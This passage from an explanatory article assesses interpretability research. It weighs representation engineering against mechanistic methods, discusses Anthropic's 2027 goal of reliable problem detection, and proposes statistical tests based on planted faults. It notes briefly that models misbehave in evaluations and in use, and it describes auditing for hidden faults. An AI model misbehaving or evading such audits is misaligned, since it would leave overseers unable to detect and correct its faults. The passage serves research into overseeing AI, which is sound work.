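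But rare cases are a problem for this approach as well. A pattern for honesty that researchers extract from ordinary examples may not match what the model does in an unusual situation, and they will not know unless they test it there. A reader objected in a comment on the article that representation engineering assumes each concept lies along a straight line in activation space, which may stop being true in cases of ambiguity or conflict, where people most need an explanation.

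Another reader, who signed as John, questioned whether the two approaches are opposites. His group had studied a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of the 15 features that this training had produced in one layer, 13 had no real effect on the model's predictions when removed. The group then found five clusters of features that tended to be active together, and three of these clusters had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is the group's own account, given in a comment, but it suggests that researchers can start with small parts and arrive at the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

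Among those who still hope for mechanistic explanation, Cammarata has the most direct reply to the list of failures. If he is right that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, the record of sparse autoencoders is little guide to what that could achieve. But his percentages describe individual neurons, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a network's behaviour can be inferred from its parts. thezvi admires the work but also says it does not show that anyone will soon solve interpretability.

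OpenAI's networks with few connections are another approach, but they will only help with the models people use if they can become nearly as capable as ordinary networks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money for mechanistic interpretability and advise people to plan as if it will fail. That is sensible for safety planning, because a plan that needs a full explanation of a model has no fallback if none arrives. But whether the research deserves less money also depends on what else the money could fund and how much a partial success would be worth. The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have moved partly towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position by working at higher levels and using simple tools, but they have kept the methods that let them look for problems nobody has identified yet.

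### The goal for 2027

None of this comes close to showing that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", which Anthropic hoped to achieve by 2027. The planted-fault exercise involved one fault, and probes detect things that someone has already thought to look for. Some of the research Lindsey describes is meant to help immediately, but the rest could take up to 18 months, until June 2028, which is after the deadline. Anthropic is unlikely to meet the goal in full. Amodei's bet that a reliable diagnostic will arrive between 2030 and 2035 could still prove correct.

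Researchers might be able to estimate what share of faults a method detects if they consider only kinds of fault they have listed in advance. Organisers could plant many different faults, so that they know the total, and have a team look for them. A method that finds only half of such faults would find five in a row about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so a team that found five out of five could reasonably claim to detect most faults of that kind. To claim that it detects at least 90 per cent, the team would need to find 29 in a row, because a method that detects exactly 90 per cent would do that less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

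The planted faults would have to resemble the ones that arise by accident. Otherwise a team could pass the test with a method that finds only the faults other researchers know how to plant. Models now misbehave often enough in evaluations and in use to provide real examples. Anthropic's investigators could hide some of these from a separate team and see whether that team finds the causes.
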